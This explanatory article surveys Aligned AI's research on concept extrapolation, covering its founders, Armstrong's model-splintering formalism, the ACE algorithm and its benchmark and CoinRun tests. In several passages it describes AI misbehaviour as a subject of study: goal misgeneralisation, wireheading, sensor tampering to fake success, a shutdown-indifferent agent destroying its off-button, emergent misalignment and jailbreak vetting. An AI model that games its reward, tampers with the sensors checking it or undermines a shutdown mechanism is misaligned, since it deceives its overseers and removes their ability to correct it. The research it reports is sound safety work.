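# Aligned AI's blog on concept extrapolation, by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman

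## The company, its blog and the problem it set out to solve

Aligned AI is a company in Oxford, England, that Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what people intend. On the company's blog, they argue that AI systems fail largely because they learn a goal in one setting and extend it badly to another. They call doing this well concept extrapolation. In *Concept extrapolation key posts*, an online sequence of his essays on the subject, Armstrong defines it as the skill of taking a concept, feature or goal defined in a narrow situation and extending it safely to a more general one. The general situation may be very strange, as in his example of a system that has to define "human beings" in terms of quantum fields, where the everyday concept hardly makes sense.

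### The founders and the company

Armstrong came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford research centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity. Filan (2022) introduced him in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of an AI safety research podcast, as a former senior researcher there who had also worked out how a civilisation might spread between galaxies by dismantling Mercury. According to his biography in the founders' slides, Gorman and Armstrong's *Measuring and removing bias in AI*, he did early work on "oracle" AIs (systems that only answer questions), on agents that people can safely interrupt, and on corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction.

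Gorman grew up in Silicon Valley, learned to program at eight and later studied business, marketing, sales and philosophy, according to *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, published by EnSpire Oxford, the university's entrepreneurship centre. She was living in San Francisco when she heard Armstrong give a talk, Lev-Ram (2023) reports in Fortune's *Meet Rebecca Gorman, whose company, Aligned AI, is trying to match up*. He argued that an AI system will get people's wants wrong if it has only data about their behaviour. Someone who buys cigarettes every day, for example, may want to smoke, or may want to stop and keep failing, and the shop's receipts fit both accounts equally well. The meeting led to joint research and then to the company. Their later publications also start from the problem that several goals can fit the same data.

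*Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)*, from the British company register, Companies House, lists the firm as a private limited company incorporated on 13 December 2021, with its registered office in Thame, Oxfordshire. The company launched publicly on 17 February 2022 with Armstrong's post *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*. The entry *Aligned AI* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes it as a benefit corporation, meaning a business that binds itself to a public purpose alongside profit. Some American states have a legal category of that name, but British company law does not, so the term describes the founders' aims rather than the company's legal status.

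Aligned AI's known funding is modest. Kahn's Fortune article *A one-year-old U.K. startup* (2023) reported that the company had recently raised $730,000 from angel investors, private individuals who back young firms, at a valuation of $24 million. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors bought about 3% of the company. Gorman, then chief executive with Armstrong as chief technology officer, told EnSpire Oxford that she had paid for the work through "bootstrapping and angel investments" and that no grants, awards or competitions had helped. The team was also small. At the launch, a third member, Oliver Daniels-Koch, joined the founders in answering the public's questions.

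### Wolves, snow and goals that fit the data

The usual illustration of the problem is an image classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort pictures into categories. Suppose engineers want one that tells wolves from huskies. They collect labelled photographs and adjust the program until its answers match the labels. By chance, every wolf in the collection is standing on snow and no husky is. Two rules therefore fit the labels perfectly, one based on the animal's shape and the other on whether the background is white. The second is much easier to learn, so the program learns it and later labels a husky in a snowy garden a wolf. Armstrong (2026) uses this case in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, where the classifier ends up taking any picture with a light background for a wolf.

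The husky in the snowy garden is *out-of-distribution*, meaning that it differs systematically from the data the system was trained on. A new photograph of a wolf on snow would not be, even if that wolf had never been photographed before. Now suppose the engineers also have a folder of new pictures, showing wolves in green forests and huskies on ice, that nobody has labelled. This is *unlabelled data*, examples from a new setting that come without correct answers. The pictures don't show which rule the engineers meant, but they are evidence that there are two rules, because snow and wolves no longer always appear together. A program that noticed this could keep both rules and ask a person about one well-chosen photograph, whereas an ordinary classifier would go on applying the snow rule with full confidence.

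The worry in alignment is mostly about agents, systems that act, rather than classifiers, which only sort things. An agent usually learns from a *reward function*, the rule that scores its behaviour in training and so stands in for its goal. Rewards leave the same kind of ambiguity as labels. In CoinRun, a simple video game that the company later used as its main test, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Armstrong points out in *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly doing what a human wants* that an agent which had learned "go to the right" therefore collected the same rewards as one that had learned "get the coin".

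Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent of this kind keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues the wrong one of the two goals. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from the more familiar fault of specification gaming, in which the designers chose a poor reward and the agent exploits it. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be correct for every situation in training, but it also fits a goal the designers didn't intend. The wolf classifier isn't strictly an example, since it doesn't pursue goals, but its error has the same origin. The failure is more serious in agents because they remain competent in the new setting. A robot that walks well towards the wrong goal in a new building can do much more damage than one that has forgotten how to walk.

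Kahn connects the idea to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a woman who was crossing the road away from any crosswalk. He says the training data had shown pedestrians only on crosswalks, so the software had learned to detect the crosswalk rather than the person.

Armstrong concedes that more photographs would probably solve the wolf problem, since a well-trained image model that has seen enough wolves and dogs could sort these pictures easily. But he argues that the extra data only brings the odd cases inside the training distribution, so the system never has to extend a concept and will still fail on the next unforeseen case. That is a fair point. It also means that success on wolves and huskies is weak evidence for any method of extrapolation, because a large model may succeed just by having seen enough similar pictures.

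### "Necessary and almost sufficient"

On 1 March 2022, two weeks after the launch, Armstrong opened a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum by listing the beliefs behind the company. He believed that a single core problem holds back AI safety research: how to extrapolate values from one context to another. He called this "value extrapolation", which is concept extrapolation applied to the concepts underlying values and rewards, and thought that solving it was "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". He also considered the problem neglected and tractable, and thought that getting solutions into use mattered as much as finding them.

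The second belief's claim of necessity is fairly easy to accept. No training set covers everything that a powerful AI system will meet, so a system that behaves well in unforeseen situations must be extending its goals correctly somehow, whatever its designers call it. The claim of near-sufficiency is much bolder. Armstrong argued for it on the grounds that a system with this skill could draw the right conclusions from human data that defines human values only imperfectly. He also held that the skill would rescue other safety proposals that fail on their own, such as designing AI systems to have little impact on the world, because "little impact" is another concept that has to keep its meaning when circumstances change. If that is right, much of alignment reduces to one skill, but treating it as one problem does not make it smaller, because the skill has to be enormous.

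Armstrong himself qualified the claim of neglect in a similar way. He listed half a dozen established fields that overlap with value extrapolation, including the detection of out-of-distribution data, transfer learning (reusing on one task what a system learned on another) and reward modelling (learning a reward function from human judgements), but he thought the problem as a whole was neglected. Four years later he was still defending the decision to group these problems under one heading, which he called a "judgement call" and the true crux of his plan.

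Readers of the launch post on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI alignment, were friendly to the venture but puzzled by its confidence. One asked what had changed to make Armstrong think the problem was solvable, and what his new approach was. Another, who had followed his work for years, downvoted the post because it didn't explain this. That reader would have welcomed an announcement that Armstrong had some good ideas and a reason to turn them into a business, but objected to the suggestion that he now knew how to build aligned AI using an approach whose merits people had disputed for years.

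Armstrong gave two reasons. He said the problem felt central in a way other approaches had not, so progress on it would count as progress on alignment in general, with no risk that one error would make all the work useless. He also said that he and his colleagues had generated some key concepts, which implied that the problem was ready to be worked on. Neither reason shows that a method works. The first explains why someone might choose the problem, and the second refers to new vocabulary and framing, which can be valuable. The reader's complaint was justified at the time, and the company's first widely reported experimental result, on CoinRun, came only in September 2023.

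Another commenter, shminux, thought the idea sounded like coherent extrapolated volition and asked what was new after a decade. That earlier proposal, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, was that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's scheme extrapolates a person and reads the values off the idealised result, while his own extrapolates features and concepts from one model of the world to another and can begin without any knowledge of human psychology. A prospective customer asked whether the company could align a 20-billion-parameter language model, and at what price. Armstrong referred the question to Gorman.

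In the most searching exchange, a questioner asked how anyone would know the problem was solved. Armstrong compared this with asking NASA in 1968 how it would know it could land on the Moon. Its engineers had solved many related problems, understood the physics, and had probed the plan for weaknesses. For value extrapolation, he wanted a method that succeeded wherever it could be fully tested and withstood attempts to break it. He also wanted inspection of the system's internals and strong theoretical arguments covering the extreme situations that nobody can test. The questioner replied that everyone in the field already aimed at most of this list, and that only the theory would be new, but it looked about as hard as understanding how machine learning generalises at all. Armstrong agreed that the list was not very novel.

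### The blog

The company published its blog on its site, buildaligned.ai, and on the newsletter platform Substack. The founders copied the main pieces to LessWrong and several of them to its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum, where readers' objections appear below them. The blog covers two subjects, concept extrapolation and the safety of language models.

The first to attract much notice belongs to the second group. *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*, by Armstrong and Gorman, appeared within days of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. It proposed that one language model, told to think like Yudkowsky, should vet users' requests before another model saw them. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* came next, and Armstrong and colleagues (2023) cite the original on the company's site in their paper on CoinRun, which they posted to the preprint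 server arXiv that September. A plainer account of the same experiment, the *Alignment can improve generalisation* post, went up on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum under Armstrong's name. Armstrong was also writing shorter theoretical pieces for LessWrong, such as *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*

After that the blog turned back to language models. Gorman's LessWrong account, rgorman, lists two posts on vetting requests, *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* and *Using Prompt Evaluation to Combat Bio-Weapon Research*, followed by *Go home GPT-4o, you're drunk*, written with Armstrong in spring 2025. The last is apparently the same text as *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*. Other researchers had found that a model trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in many unrelated ways. Armstrong and Gorman repeated the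 training and argued that the model had lost its inhibitions rather than turned malicious. Their post appears to be the last the founders signed together.

### Whether the company is still active

There are fewer records after that. Companies House listed Aligned AI Limited as active in spring 2024, when the firm had just filed its yearly confirmation of its details and had until September to submit its 2023 accounts. An active listing shows only that the company legally exists. The joint post of 2025 is better evidence that someone is working there, though it is evidence more about the founders than the business.

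In August 2026 Armstrong returned to the subject in a series of posts under a new name, value generalisation, meaning an AI system's ability to extend human values correctly to situations nobody has met before. The series includes a two-part theory of change, which explains how the work is meant to achieve its goal. The first part, *Value generalisation theory of change*, argues that most alignment failures are failures of this ability. In the second, dated 31 August, Armstrong proposes to create "either a research program or a commercial entity" with a small team, moderate computing power, and money from investors or grants. He also sought collaborators and critics, and named Aligned AI's research as one of the foundations of the new programme. He did not present the venture as a continuation of the company or write that the company had closed, so the company's current status is unclear.

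## How concept extrapolation is meant to work

The theory behind the blog dates from 2020, before the company existed, and its steps have barely changed since. Designers define a goal in terms of features such as "smile", "coin" or "temperature", which an AI system uses to describe the world. Then the world changes, or the system learns more about it, and features that used to occur together no longer do. The system has to produce several candidate versions of the old goal that make sense in the new situation. It then either chooses one or acts in a way that is tolerable under all of them.

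### From happy videos to happy people

Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for the breakdown of the features or concepts that define a goal when the world, or the AI's model of it, changes. It happens to people too. Armstrong's slides *"Generalised" models* give the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose strong loyalties rarely conflicted. When Yugoslavia broke up a few years later, such a person had to find out which loyalty mattered most.

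After a change of this kind, some concepts have one obvious successor and others have several. Energy in relativity is not quite the same as Newtonian energy, but physicists had little doubt about what to carry over. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Armstrong pointed out that the everyday notion of temperature led both to a precise quantity in physics and to the study of how heat and cold feel.

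Armstrong's main example for AI is a system that earns a high reward for videos of happy people and a lower one for videos of sad people. Read literally, its goal is to make more happy videos. This fits the training data perfectly, because the reward only ever measured videos, and a powerful enough system might fill the universe with them. Another reading is that the videos are records of real people, whose happiness goes with certain reactions and hormones. This fits the data slightly less well, but far better than a theory about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong therefore expects a system with a good model of the world to rank the intended goal quite high among its explanations. He called this a strong belief that he had not proved.

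Filling the universe with videos would be *wireheading*, in which a system captures the measurement of its reward and neglects what the measurement was for. Armstrong hoped to find a formula that identifies wireheading without referring to human values, and thought there was a 40% chance that one exists. Designers could use it to rule out the literal reading and leave the system with the next best candidate, happy people.

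Armstrong told Filan that asking a human to choose between candidates was only a stopgap for today's systems, though many readers had assumed the method relied on it, and that the harder task was getting the right candidate onto the list, since ordinary machine learning produces just one. If a system's candidates are happy people and happy videos, he said, "most of the battle is already won". That may be right for happiness, because real people caused the videos and a good model of the world would include those people. It is less obvious for a goal such as human flourishing in a very strange future, because nothing in today's world corresponds to what the system would have to find.

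### The formalism

Armstrong gave the idea a mathematical form in a long post of 2020. Its technical companion, *Technical model refinement formalism*, defines a model *M* by three objects:

- *F*, a set of features
- *E*, a set of environments, meaning the combinations of feature values for which the model roughly holds
- *Q*, a probability distribution, which gives the chances of some feature values in the light of others

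A new model *M′* *refines* the old one if it covers the same environments and predicts at least as well. A translation, *q*, maps an environment in the new model to one in the old model by dropping the extra detail.

Armstrong's standard example uses gases. In the old model, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and *Q* is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which treats all gases alike. It predicts that one mole of any gas in a one-litre vessel at 300 kelvin has a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres. The new model adds features that differ between gases, such as the space the molecules take up, and uses the van der Waals equation. With the usual constants, this gives about 25.2 atmospheres for helium and 22.1 for carbon dioxide. Translating from the new model to the old discards which gas is in the vessel, so a single environment in the old model corresponds to many in the new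 one. In a 25-litre vessel, at around one atmosphere, both gases stay within half a per cent of the old prediction, so the refinement hardly matters.

Suppose an agent has the goal of keeping the one-litre vessel below 25 atmospheres. Under the ideal gas law, this is practically the same as never putting in more than one mole, so following either rule would earn the same reward. In the new model the rules conflict, because one mole of helium obeys the quantity rule but breaks the pressure rule. A new reward function *G′* is an acceptable extension of the old one, *G*, when it gives the old scores wherever the old model applied. Formally, *G′*(*e′*) = *G*(*q*(*e′*)) for every new environment *e′* that translates into an old one. The reward function splinters when several natural extensions meet this condition but disagree elsewhere.

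The word "natural" matters because, without some restriction, any change at all would splinter every goal. For example, one acceptable extension of a rule that counts red objects would be a rule that counts every red object except a particular one that turned up yesterday. Armstrong restricted the definition to extensions that are simple to state, and admitted that the definition was full of caveats and "weaselly terms".

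Armstrong concluded from the formalism that a system should always check for splintering against its training environment, not just against its most recent model. Suppose an agent is rewarded in training for finding red objects, all of which are cubes, and at first perceives only colour. In the wider world it settles on the goal "count red objects", and later it learns to perceive shape. If it compares its new model only with the previous one, it sees no ambiguity, since its goal is already about colour. But if it goes back to the training data, it finds that the designers may have meant cubes.

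An early reader objected that Armstrong had linked splintering too closely to moving out of distribution, because a system splinters by revising its own model, while moving out of distribution happens to it. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs will fail on a white cat even though its set of features stays the same. Armstrong answered that the remedies may be similar. The reader agreed but thought the distinction mattered for prevention. Most neural networks have a fixed set of features, which limits how directly anyone can apply the mathematics to them.

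Armstrong told Filan that he built the formalism to assure himself that any change of world-model, however strange, could be written in one language. He later recast it in category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. But the formalism is so general that he could easily construct toy cases where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. He did not know whether it was useful "except as a thinking tool". He felt that the difficulty of extending human values was far more a matter for experiment, so the company began with image classifiers.

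### Acting on several candidates at once

A system that cannot decide between candidates might compromise. Armstrong mentioned a cautious method, which is to add the logarithms of the candidates' values. Suppose the system trained on happy videos has ten units of resources, and each unit can either make one person happy or produce ten videos.

| Happy people | Videos | Plain sum | Sum of logarithms (base 10) |
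|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | minus infinity |
| 1 | 90 | 91 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 50 | 55 | 2.40 |
| 9 | 10 | 19 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | minus infinity |

A system that maximises the plain sum makes only videos, because they take fewer resources to make. One that maximises the sum of logarithms splits its resources evenly, since an outcome worth nothing under either candidate scores minus infinity. The split would be the same if each unit made a thousand videos, because multiplying a candidate's value by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm. This means nobody has to decide how many videos are worth one person. Armstrong similarly argued that the Mona Lisa's value in human lives is undefined, but that most people's answers lead to a world with both art and living people.

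The method can waste resources, though. If only people matter, the system has wasted half of its resources. If the right candidate is on a list with nine useless ones that compete for the same resources, only a tenth goes to the right one. This kind of caution works only when the list is short and most of the candidates are sensible.

### Filan's objection from exact opposites

Filan attacked this weak point with an example about his bank balance. His goal might be for the balance to be high, or for it to be high until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that grows every day, reaches a certain length, and low after that. Both candidates fit everything he has done so far, but once the blockchain reaches that length they are exact opposites, so no outcome is good under both. Adding the logarithms of the two scores doesn't help. If the balance can run from 0 to 100, and one candidate's score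 rises with it while the other's falls, the sum is highest at 50, so the system would hold Filan's savings at half of what he wants. The world also has many other quantities that keep growing, so there is always one at a level nobody has seen before.

Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly. He said that conservative combination was "more a placeholder than a full method" and that it fails for strictly antagonistic values. A goal of making paperclips combines easily with human flourishing, because the world can have more of both, but a goal of causing extreme suffering doesn't. As for the blockchain, a real wish to reverse one's preferences should leave traces, such as remarks about cashing out. Without them, he would ignore the reversal, just as scientists ignore the theory that emeralds will turn blue on some future date.

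Filan asked how a programmer would write this down. Armstrong suggested scoring each candidate on several criteria, including simplicity, the absence of random reversals, and agreement with people's preferences about their own preferences. He also suggested that odd candidates would tend to cancel out, since for each one that reverses a value there is another that doubles it. But the cancellation is only partial. If the normal candidate gives a value a weight of 1, the reversed one −1 and the doubled one 2, the average is about 0.67, so the value is weakened but not lost. With only the normal and reversed candidates, as Filan pointed out, the average is zero, which leaves the system with no values at all.

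Armstrong then compared the difficulty with the problem of induction, which asks what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Scientists manage without solving that problem because they start with a sense of which theories are reasonable, and perhaps AI designers can manage without solving it too. Filan concluded that the system would need a similar starting point for concepts. Armstrong would build it from simplicity and from evidence of what people value. So the method needs a fair amount of human judgement at the start, and the theory doesn't yet specify how much or in what form.

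### Coherent extrapolated volition and the test of success

Armstrong gave two reasons for extending concepts rather than an idealised person, in reply to the charge that value extrapolation is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition renamed. First, the process of idealising a person might drift towards a bad result and stay there. Second, it assumes that the system can connect its internal symbols to real things, since it needs a correct concept of a person before it can idealise one. The happy-video example is meant to help with that connection.

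The two proposals start in different places but later come closer together. Armstrong listed several ways of settling conflicts for Filan, including people's preferences about their preferences, and human feedback idealised as people themselves would want. Both are close to Yudkowsky's scheme. Another commenter raised a problem that the proposals share. Economists and logicians have proved that no method of combining many people's preferences meets every reasonable condition. Armstrong replied that combining preferences is much more feasible in practice, where designers can put them on a reasonable scale and add them up. He also said that some uses, such as an AI system designed to have little impact, don't require combining preferences at all.

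Armstrong's answer to the objection that nobody could tell when the problem was solved is less satisfying. He first said that theorems about the algorithm's inner workings would provide the proof, and then offered his comparison with the Moon landing and a list of conditions. One condition was that an AI system could successfully run a school from a list of moral principles, which people could check by visiting the school. No comparable check exists for the extreme futures that most concern him. For those, Armstrong relies on theoretical models that nobody has yet built, whereas NASA's engineers already had the physics to calculate in advance what would happen on the Moon.

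In 2026 Armstrong told a commenter that designers could test, and to some extent prove, that a system generalises human values at least as well as any human would. This standard is clearer, but it assumes that humans generalise their values well. A reader had questioned that assumption in 2022, arguing that people extend their values tolerably well while they live among others like themselves and benefit from cooperating with them, but that little is known about how they would do in other conditions. Armstrong said then that he put little weight on the human example except as something to investigate, but his new programme relies on it heavily.

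### The 2026 restatement

The posts of August 2026 distinguish three ways in which an AI system can carry values into new situations. In *naive* generalisation, it applies its existing categories unchanged, like the classifier that labels any image with a light background as a wolf. In *guided* generalisation, people keep correcting it, so the skill is theirs. In *explicit* generalisation, the system has its own mechanism for extending concepts, and human help is useful but not essential. Armstrong argues for the explicit kind because a system may accurately predict what people would think best and still do something else. Designers who can identify the mechanism can build it into the system's goals.

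Armstrong divides the work into three stages. A system must first notice that a situation is new in a way that matters to values, then work out which concepts apply. Finally, it must reach a decision, criticise it and revise it, with outside feedback where possible. In principle, the first stage deals with Filan's clocks, since a longer blockchain is new but irrelevant, but Armstrong hasn't published a way to compute relevance. When a reader asked whether he planned to train language models on transcripts of people reasoning about unfamiliar moral problems, he said no, because people don't talk themselves through noticing that something doesn't fit. He declined to share all the details of his plan.

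The argument also relies heavily on the claim that alignment cannot be split into simpler problems that researchers solve separately. Armstrong bases this partly on his earlier work on such problems. He helped design agents that are indifferent to being switched off. Such an agent won't resist the off-button, but it may melt the button down to make a commemorative coin. To respect the button's purpose, the agent must generalise that purpose, which brings in other values. The examples are good, but they show only that each partial method has gaps when used alone. Several methods together might be enough, and Armstrong's own three stages are a decomposition of sorts, since he says that each would be valuable even without the others.

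The other claim is that value generalisation will make AI systems more capable, but greater capability will not help them to generalise values. To extend "smiling" towards "happiness", a system has to learn how smiles, hormones and reported feelings are related and when one occurs without the others, and it could use the same skill for any other goal. Armstrong thinks empirical skill doesn't help with values in the same way, because a purely empirical system can drop concepts that stop being useful. Scientists kept "heat" and discarded "vitalism", the theory of a special life force, but an AI system told to prevent suffering must not discard "suffering". This shows that the two skills have different standards of success, but not that empirical skill is no help in generalising values. The happy-video example suggests that it does help, since a better model of the world makes the right candidate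 easy to find.

### Do language models lack strong generalisation?

Armstrong's boldest claim in the 2026 posts is that "strong generalisation", the mix of abilities that lets people work and plan in novel situations, is uniquely human. He thinks language models remix their training data, and human experts supply the generalisation by keeping them on course. He tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a scenario based on the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a man grips "one of his fellows" by the neck and denies that this fellow, who is small, pale and a bit stupid, is human. The model's answer identified the story but didn't raise the possibility that the fellow was a chicken. This is weak evidence, because most human readers would probably also assume the fellow was a person, and Armstrong concedes that the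 wording was misleading.

In 2026, AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is strong evidence against the general form of the claim. A proof that specialists had failed to find for years is hard to describe as a remix of training data.

These results are much weaker evidence about values. A computer can check a proof, and a system can try thousands of ideas and keep what works. Armstrong himself says that values have no such ground truth, and the evidence on them is mixed. Qureshi (2026), introducing a podcast interview with the researcher Owain Evans, reports that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and that stronger models are more vulnerable. Such models clearly generalise, but in a way nobody intended. The second finding also fits Armstrong's view that capability alone won't fix the problem.

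On the other side, in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and a weaker effect persisted after further training. Good behaviour can therefore spread from ordinary data with no explicit mechanism, a route to alignment that Armstrong considers unreliable. He could fairly reply that the result doesn't address the hard part, because the models were small and a better evaluation score doesn't establish sound judgement in situations no human has met.

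Armstrong says the programme doesn't depend on his claim about language models. If they do develop strong generalisation, he has less reason to worry that his research will add to their capabilities, but the research becomes more urgent. This has probably now happened, and it weakens one of his arguments for starting early, which was that value generalisation is safer to develop while models are still weak and easy to control.

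## The ACE algorithm and its tests

Aligned AI produces candidate goals with ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. ACE compares the labelled training data with unlabelled data from a new setting and looks for two interpretations of the goal that agree on the training data but disagree on some of the new data.

### Features that come apart

Armstrong's simplest example, which he gave on AXRP, uses pictures of two digits, one above the other. Each training picture shows either two zeros, labelled "zero", or two ones, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, and either is enough to get the label right. But the upper left curve of the top zero is also enough, as is any other fragment of either digit, so hundreds of rules fit the labels.

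The example then adds unlabelled pictures in which a zero sits above a one, or a one above a zero. The top and bottom digits differ in these pictures, but the fragments of each digit still occur together, so only two rules are worth separating, one based on the top digit and one on the bottom. If the new pictures had joined the left half of one digit to the right half of another, the useful division would have been different. Armstrong said this insight came from building image classifiers rather than from the theory.

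In 2022 the company released a public test of this ability with the post *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each picture shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled pictures, the word always matches the face. The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations, and from them a program has to produce two classifiers, one for faces and one for words. The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled pictures in which word and face conflict. A low mix rate makes the task harder, because fewer pictures reveal the difference.

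The company's own method, apparently an early version of ACE, scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%. A program can reach 0.75 without separating the features, so these scores are less impressive than they look. For example, if both of its classifiers read only the word, one classifies every word correctly and the other classifies about half of the faces correctly.

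One reader thought the task had more to do with clustering than with unfamiliar situations. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, find the two that match the labelled pictures, and pair up the groups in the two possible ways. Another asked how the organisers would stop people from cropping the pictures so that one classifier saw only faces and the other only words. The company answered that it would ask them not to cheat. The first reader pointed out that a customer buying a safety product would want it to contain that sort of knowledge. The company replied that it had in mind a tool to help engineers who already know their field, by warning them when features splinter in a working system. Such a tool would be useful, but building it is a much smaller job than aligning an autonomous agent.

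A second demonstration recreated an old and probably invented story about a Pentagon tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman trained an image model on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark ones. It separated the training pictures perfectly but did badly on new pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. Their algorithm then used the new pictures to find a second classifier. From the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most, a person could tell that one classifier responded to brightness and the other to tanks.

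The post contains sample pictures but no accuracy figures. One reader asked for technical details, saying he didn't know what to take from the post without them, and was told that a paper would follow. In 2026 Armstrong extended his concession about the wolf pictures to the tanks. He now wants tests that control what information a program may use, which was also the point of the question about cropping.

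### Making two classifiers disagree

Other researchers had already published methods of this kind, known as diversification. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, cite two of them. Teney and colleagues train a collection of models and penalise those whose gradients are aligned, which pushes the models to rely on different features. Lee, Yao and Finn (2023), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, present DivDis, which gives one model several output "heads" that each produce an answer. DivDis trains every head to fit the labelled data, but penalises heads if one's answers on the unlabelled data help predict another's. A few extra labels then determine which head to use. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced a third method, D-BAT, which trains models to agree on the training data and disagree on the new data.

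In 2023 Aligned AI called ACE proprietary and did not explain how it worked. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues published a version for image and text classifiers in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). It has two heads that both learn the labelled data. The designer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, say 10%. From each batch of unlabelled pictures, ACE selects that share, taking the ones the heads come closest to labelling in opposite ways. It trains the heads to be confident in those opposite labels and ignores the rest of the batch.

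For a chosen picture that the first head should label 0 and the second should label 1, the penalty is −log *p*₁(0) − log *p*₂(1), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities the heads assign. If *p*₁(0) is 0.9 and *p*₂(1) is 0.8, the penalty is about 0.33 in natural logarithms. It falls to zero as both probabilities approach 1.

The faces example shows why it matters that ACE ignores the other pictures. Suppose that half of the words are "HAPPY", half of the faces smile, and word and face conflict in 10% of the pictures. A perfect pair of classifiers then agrees on the other 90%. D-BAT penalises all of this agreement. DivDis penalises any information that one head's answers reveal about the other's, which is about 0.53 bits per picture for the perfect pair. That penalty would disappear only at a mix rate of 50%. ACE with a bound of 10% gives the perfect pair no penalty.

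Daniels and colleagues prove more generally that the correct pair gets the best possible ACE score whenever the bound is no higher than the true share of each kind of conflict. For DivDis this happens at only one mix rate, and for D-BAT only when every new picture is a conflict. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the correct pair, because other pairs may score equally well. It fits other researchers' earlier finding, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, that diversification methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data.

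The team also compared the methods on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and waterbirds in which the background usually matches the bird. The last column gives each method's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

| Method | Bird | Background | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
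| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

With the higher bound, ACE is clearly better than DivDis at identifying the background. Its lead of 3.2 points in the last column is less convincing, since the DivDis result there varied by about 8 points either way. With the lower bound, ACE hardly improves on ordinary training in the worst case. So the designer has to know roughly how often the features conflict in the new setting, which is hard to estimate in advance. The team suggests trying many bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the fit, but admits that it used the true answers to help choose the cut-off for "noticeably".

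The other weakness the team reports, a more basic one, is that two heads can satisfy ACE by disagreeing about something irrelevant, as long as both fit the labels. Nothing in the loss function rules this out. It is a practical form of Filan's objection about the bank balance and the blockchain. The team suggests addressing it with techniques from other fields.

One of the 2025 tests is closer to the concerns of AI safety. A model learns to predict whether sensors will report a good outcome, such as a diamond still being in its vault. The sensors are known to be accurate in some cases, but in others an AI agent may have tampered with them. The task is to tell real successes from faked ones. On the diamond test, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method, which looks for traces of tampering. On a second test, with generated stories, it did worse than that method but much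 better than the simpler ones. ACE used no sensor readings from the suspect cases, so it might still work against an agent skilled enough to leave no traces.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known test of ACE came two years before the method was public and used an agent rather than a classifier. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past lava and monsters to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues had turned the game into a test of goal misgeneralisation in a 2022 paper by moving the coin away from the right-hand end after training.

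Armstrong and colleagues take their formal definition from that study. Let *R* be the intended reward, *E* the set of training levels and *E′* the set of new ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and π<sup>*R*</sup> is a policy that earns as much of *R* as possible. An agent with policy π misgeneralises if there is some other reward *R′* for which:

- in *E*, π ≈ π<sup>*R′*</sup> ≈ π<sup>*R*</sup>
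- in *E′*, π ≈ π<sup>*R′*</sup>, but π<sup>*R′*</sup> is not close to π<sup>*R*</sup>.

In CoinRun, *R* is 1 when the agent first touches the coin, and *R′* is 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. The definition is about behaviour, so it applies whether or not the agent has anything like a goal inside it.

The standard agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. The ACE agent went through a longer procedure:

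1. It played levels with the coin at the right and recorded which situations earned a reward. Each record held the last two frames, because a single frame doesn't show how the agent is moving, and a grey bar that encoded its action.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly to the right, and saved the first 50 time steps of each. It received no reward there.
3. ACE compared the two sets of records and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.
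4. A person looked at one high-scoring picture for each candidate and chose the coin. This choice is a single bit of information.
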